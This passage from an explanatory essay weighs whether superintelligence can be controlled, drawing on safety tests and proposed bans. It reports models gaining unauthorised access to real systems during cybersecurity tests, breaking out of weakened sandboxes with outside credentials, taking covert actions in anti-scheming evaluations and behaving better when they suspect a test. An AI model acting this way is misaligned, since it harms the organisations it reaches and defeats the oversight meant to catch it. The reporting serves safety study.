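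Real failures tend to cluster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, and nothing else as severe (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access and a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The rate was much higher in a separate hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where testers had deliberately enabled internet access and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to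 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Failure can be common under certain conditions even when the average failure rate is tiny. This clustering also makes failures easier to prevent once people find those conditions, and AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng expects this kind of learning to work for AI in general. InternetUA's *Чи вийде ШІ з-під людського контролю* (2026) reports his comparison with aviation. Nobody controls an aircraft perfectly, because of wind and other factors, and early crashes killed people, but experience gradually made flying much safer. Ng accepts that nobody will ever have absolute control over AI either, and that AI failures have already done harm. He thinks people have enough control to keep improving, since engineers usually increase a complex system's abilities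 step by step and improve its controls along the way.

Ng's comparison with aviation works for failures that people can recover from, because after every plane crash there were people left to investigate it. Yampolskiy points out that people may get several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the worst case. For unrecoverable failures, the comparison depends on whether lessons from weaker systems still apply to the first system capable of causing one. Those lessons are more likely to apply if each system is only slightly more capable than the last.

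van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, also start from the view that full alignment is impossible. Writing about robots that keep learning after release, they propose making misalignment acceptable, which means that the remaining risk is limited, justified and open to reassessment. They compare this to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the builders do, so the builders keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. They also warn that a system very close to full alignment may still learn some unacceptable behaviour, so closeness alone is the wrong target. The approach suits a household robot, because its designers can limit how much damage it does. Nobody knows how to make the ground soft for a superintelligence.

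### What tests of current models show

Developers already measure partial safety in AI models. AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in weakened-sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

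That is roughly a thirteenfold drop, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused it. Interventions on the same model are better evidence of cause. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried several at deployment, including telling the model about the sandbox and its rules, checking its actions before they run, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. With these measures, models reached outside the sandbox up to 96% less often.

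Training can also make a large difference. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and the experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is checking.

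This problem affects the newest models too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, but the low rates of misbehaviour can't show whether it does. Suppose, for illustration, that a model suspects a test in 96% of cases, always behaves well in those, and misbehaves in 3.1% of cases overall. It would then be misbehaving in about 78% of the cases where it suspects nothing, compared with 3.1% if suspicion made no difference.

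In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) asks Anthropic to find out where in such a range its models fall. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

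These measurements show that safety work can change how often AI systems misbehave, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. They don't show that the overall danger is falling, because a thirteenfold drop in the failure rate leaves the number of failures unchanged if people use the systems thirteen times as much, and each failure may do more damage as the systems become more capable. Test results and real incidents can also raise estimates of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

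These results are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The tests count misbehaviour that people or other AI models can recognise, and a superintelligence might misbehave in ways that neither would notice, or it might recognise every test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that a model's capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If misbehaviour fell over a long period as capabilities rose, in tests that the models couldn't tell from ordinary use, that would be some evidence that the trend might continue. But the sandbox and training results cover only a few models, and the newest often suspects that it is being tested.

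## Not building superintelligence as the alternative

Proof that nobody can control a superintelligence would be a reason not to build one. It would be a reason to give up only if somebody were going to build it anyway, which is the third step in the fatalist's argument. Many people who think control is impossible, or at least out of reach for now, reject that step and campaign against building superintelligence.

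### How long to stop for

Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence. "A pause is not enough," he said in his September 2026 interview on The Great Simplification. He would still allow narrow AI, even systems far better than any person at their one job. For protein folding, for example, developers would train a model on that problem instead of on all available data, and people would use it as a tool for curing diseases. He thinks such tools could supply all the economic and scientific benefits people hope to get from superintelligence.

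The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a halt until alignment is solved. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". This prediction does not rule out success with better methods.

The campaign group ControlAI calls for a prohibition on superintelligence that applies to everyone, everywhere. Its website, *Superintelligent AI*, lists more than 125 UK and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

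Landry and Ellen argue that self-sufficient machinery would eventually make the environment lethal to humans, and they want to restrict AI development more generally. Ellen works with artists, environmentalists and military veterans on lawsuits and lobbying over data piracy, pollution from computing and misuse of models. These campaigns could slow AI companies without anyone having to convince a judge that alignment is impossible.

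If alignment is impossible, a halt "until it's solved" would never end, and MIRI's proposal amounts to Yampolskiy's ban. The two differ only if alignment is possible, because then MIRI's halt could end, while a permanent ban would give up whatever an aligned superintelligence could offer. People who aren't sure whether alignment is possible can support either for now.

A conditional halt needs someone to decide when the condition has been met, and companies and governments would press them to decide that it has. If alignment is insoluble and the decision-maker has a 1% chance each year of wrongly concluding otherwise, the chance of that mistake within 69 years is about 50%. A permanent ban has a similar weakness, because a later government can repeal it.

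### What researchers would still do

If control is impossible, the search for a way to control superintelligence will fail. But safety researchers would have plenty of other work.

Anyone who argues from impossibility against building superintelligence would first have to establish that alignment is impossible, since the existing proofs rule out only guarantees and a checker that works on every system. Yampolskiy quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as saying that finding out the problem is impossible "makes it more likely that we can all coordinate" not to build dangerous AI, since nobody wants to build an unaligned system. Christiano saw no strong evidence of impossibility, however. In his view, people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, so early failures are weak evidence of how hard a problem is.

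A finding that alignment is impossible would help people coordinate only if it convinced them. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a forum post from before ChatGPT that its author no longer endorses, argues that if current alignment efforts are doomed, smart people outside the field need to be able to verify the reasoning as easily as possible. A theorem that rests on a disputed definition of "control" is unlikely to persuade a government to give up what it sees as a decisive technology.

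Researchers would also need to find the boundary between systems people can control and systems they can't. Yampolskiy's test is roughly whether someone can list the possible failures in advance. A tester can check that a flight-booking program doesn't choose a departure later than the date the passenger needs to arrive, but nobody knows what to check for in a system that invents new physics. Most useful systems are somewhere in between, and several narrow tools working together might act like a general one. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper includes a warning about this from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who was speaking for himself and not the institute. Bensinger thought that building "tools, not agents" would either fail or run into much the same hazards, and that the distinction probably misleads more than it helps. If he is right, a ban that exempts tools needs a better criterion than whether a system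 is called a tool.

Someone would also have to notice when a system was approaching that line. Yampolskiy points out that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but that a sufficiently capable system could escape during the test. Researchers would therefore need ways to predict dangerous capabilities before training finishes, for example by studying smaller models.

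Finally, a ban needs inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden system or running permitted ones, preferably without seeing all of the operator's trade secrets. Developing methods for this is technical work that would be useful even if alignment is impossible.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable and people must not develop very advanced AI. Anthropic said its role would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent catastrophe, and to sound the alarm so that institutions could stop dangerous AI from being built. In nearly pessimistic scenarios, the world might halt AI progress while safety research continued. Anthropic added that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist,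 which makes it hard to know when to sound the alarm.

Anthropic's public position in 2026 is closer to the intermediate case. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the council in September that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly". He asked countries to agree on common standards for testing for loss of control and to work out how to verify what models can do. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for slower AI development. Amodei evidently thinks good management is possible, and Anthropic still builds some of the most capable models.

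### Whether someone will build it anyway

The main argument that superintelligence is inevitable is that AI development is a race. If one company or country stops, the others continue and take its place, so it gains nothing by stopping. The futility post adds that the leading groups have similar computing power and learn from each other's research, so when one can build AGI, the others will soon be able to as well, and only one has to deploy it.

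Yampolskiy accepts that everyone has to stop at the same time, and he wants the United States and China to put pressure on the leading companies. A law can end the race between companies within a country because it binds them all at once. The race between countries is harder to stop, but he thinks only the United States and China can currently build such systems.

Whether the United States and China have to race depends on what they think the winner gets. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying in September, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." That assumes the winner stays in control. Yampolskiy argues that leaders who want to keep power shouldn't build superintelligence, since neither Trump nor the Chinese Communist Party would be in charge afterwards.

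A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Two governments each decide whether to build a superintelligence. Sole control of one is worth 10 to the government that gets it and −10 to its rival. Losing control of it is worth −100 to each government, and if neither builds one, both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives one government's expected payoffs.

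| Chance that control works | Rival stops: build / stop | Rival builds: build / stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 / 0 | 0 / −10 |
| 10% | −89 / 0 | −90 / −91 |
| 0% | −100 / 0 | −100 / −100 |

If control is certain to work, each government does better by building superintelligence, whatever its rival does. If control has only a 10% chance of working, a government that trusts its rival to stop should also stop, because building would be a disaster. But if it expects its rival to build, it does slightly better by building too. The two governments could therefore keep an agreement to stop if both doubted that control would work and each could check on the other. In this model, evidence that control is impossible and ways to inspect a rival both make the third premise less likely to be true.

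The model leaves out the profits from systems short of superintelligence. These systems are valuable and, so far, mostly controllable, and nobody knows exactly how capable a system must be to become dangerous. Each competitor therefore has a reason to build slightly more capable systems than the others, even if none of them wants to build a dangerous one.

History gives some support to both sides. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and no one has yet confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and decades later scientists detected emissions in the atmosphere from someone breaking the ban in eastern China. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which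 had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret programme. None of these cases is very close to AI. Cloned babies offered nobody a military advantage, industry had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and the nuclear powers kept the weapons they already had.

Commenters on the futility post doubted that governments would act in time. One thought they wouldn't coordinate even if godlike aliens threatened them with eternal suffering. Another said that governments restrict a technology only after it has done obvious harm, and that AI would need a disaster on the scale of 9/11. The US Commerce Department later acted without such a disaster, using export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A withdrawal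 of a few weeks is far from a permanent worldwide ban, but it shows that a government can stop a leading AI company.

### Enforcing a ban and defining its target

Training the most capable models takes large data centres and specialised chips that few factories can make, which gives inspectors something to look for. But the chips can be moved between countries. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. He said he hadn't known about it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

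Better algorithms are a bigger problem in the long run, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. A limit on computing power that works today may be far too loose in ten years. One commenter on the futility post argued that restricting hardware would encourage research into efficiency. A ban would therefore have to become stricter over time, and might eventually have to cover research as well as large training runs. But a ban that failed after 20 years would still have given people 20 more years, and the fatalist argument holds only if that delay is worthless.

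Defining the banned systems is also difficult. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This threshold is much lower than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet it. The bill would also ban AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That ability is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to demonstrate safely. Roll Call describes a further ban on systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive humans. Existing models have acted covertly in tests, so this ban might also cover a lot of current AI.

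A broad definition of superintelligence would ban useful products and lose political support, while a narrow one might not cover a dangerous system until it was too late. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. To allow those breakthroughs and still stop superintelligence, lawmakers would need research that fatalists consider pointless, on where to draw the line between safe and dangerous systems.

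### Law and politics in December 2026

No US federal law bans superintelligence or limits how fast AI capabilities may grow. The Sanders–Casar bill, unveiled in September, would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that violated it would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

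Three less drastic proposals have since appeared or returned in revised form. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, the strongest of them. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also let a federal AI standards centre require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". They write that this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. The act would slow AI development without prohibiting it, but it's the first of these bills to deal directly with AI that speeds up its own development.

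Most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. The sponsors reserve that power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office. Its usefulness therefore depends on how well the government can recognise such models.

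Of the other two bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. The Democrats take control of Congress in January, which may help all these bills, but Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto them.

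His administration prefers to work with the companies, as Robles reported in September in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since promised to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. But the promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

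International agreement is even less advanced. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Talks like these could lead to inspections, but neither country has agreed to stop anything. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected a pause and new global institutions to constrain AI at the Security Council that same week.

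All this makes a worldwide ban unlikely in the near future, but it doesn't make superintelligence inevitable. The politics have moved quickly. Hashim and colleagues note that a few months before these bills, politicians were mostly making vague statements that someone should do something about AI.

### Safety research as cover

Some people who want a ban object that safety research helps companies keep building AI. A company with a respected safety team looks responsible to lawmakers and job candidates, and may use that reputation to argue against stricter rules. Yampolskiy makes a related complaint that companies release models that failed their tests. Such tests may reassure people without changing anything.

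A dispute over Anthropic in October 2026 gave critics an example. The company has long argued that being among the leaders in AI gives it a voice in Washington to push for tough regulation. Then Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

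The objection is a good reason to distrust companies that judge their own safety, but a weaker reason to stop the research. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI with or without safety teams, and if the researchers left, outsiders would know less about what the models do. Safety findings have also helped the case for regulation. When Jacobs presented the SAFE AI Act, she complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Some of the best evidence of such behaviour comes from the developers' investigations.

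How much cover the research provides depends largely on who acts on the results. If only the company decides what to do about a failed test, it can publish the result and release the model anyway. Under the MONITOR Act, the same result could be grounds for refusing approval. The objection also applies much more to work that mainly makes a powerful model reliable enough to sell than to attempts to prove that control is impossible, or to methods for catching someone who breaks a ban.
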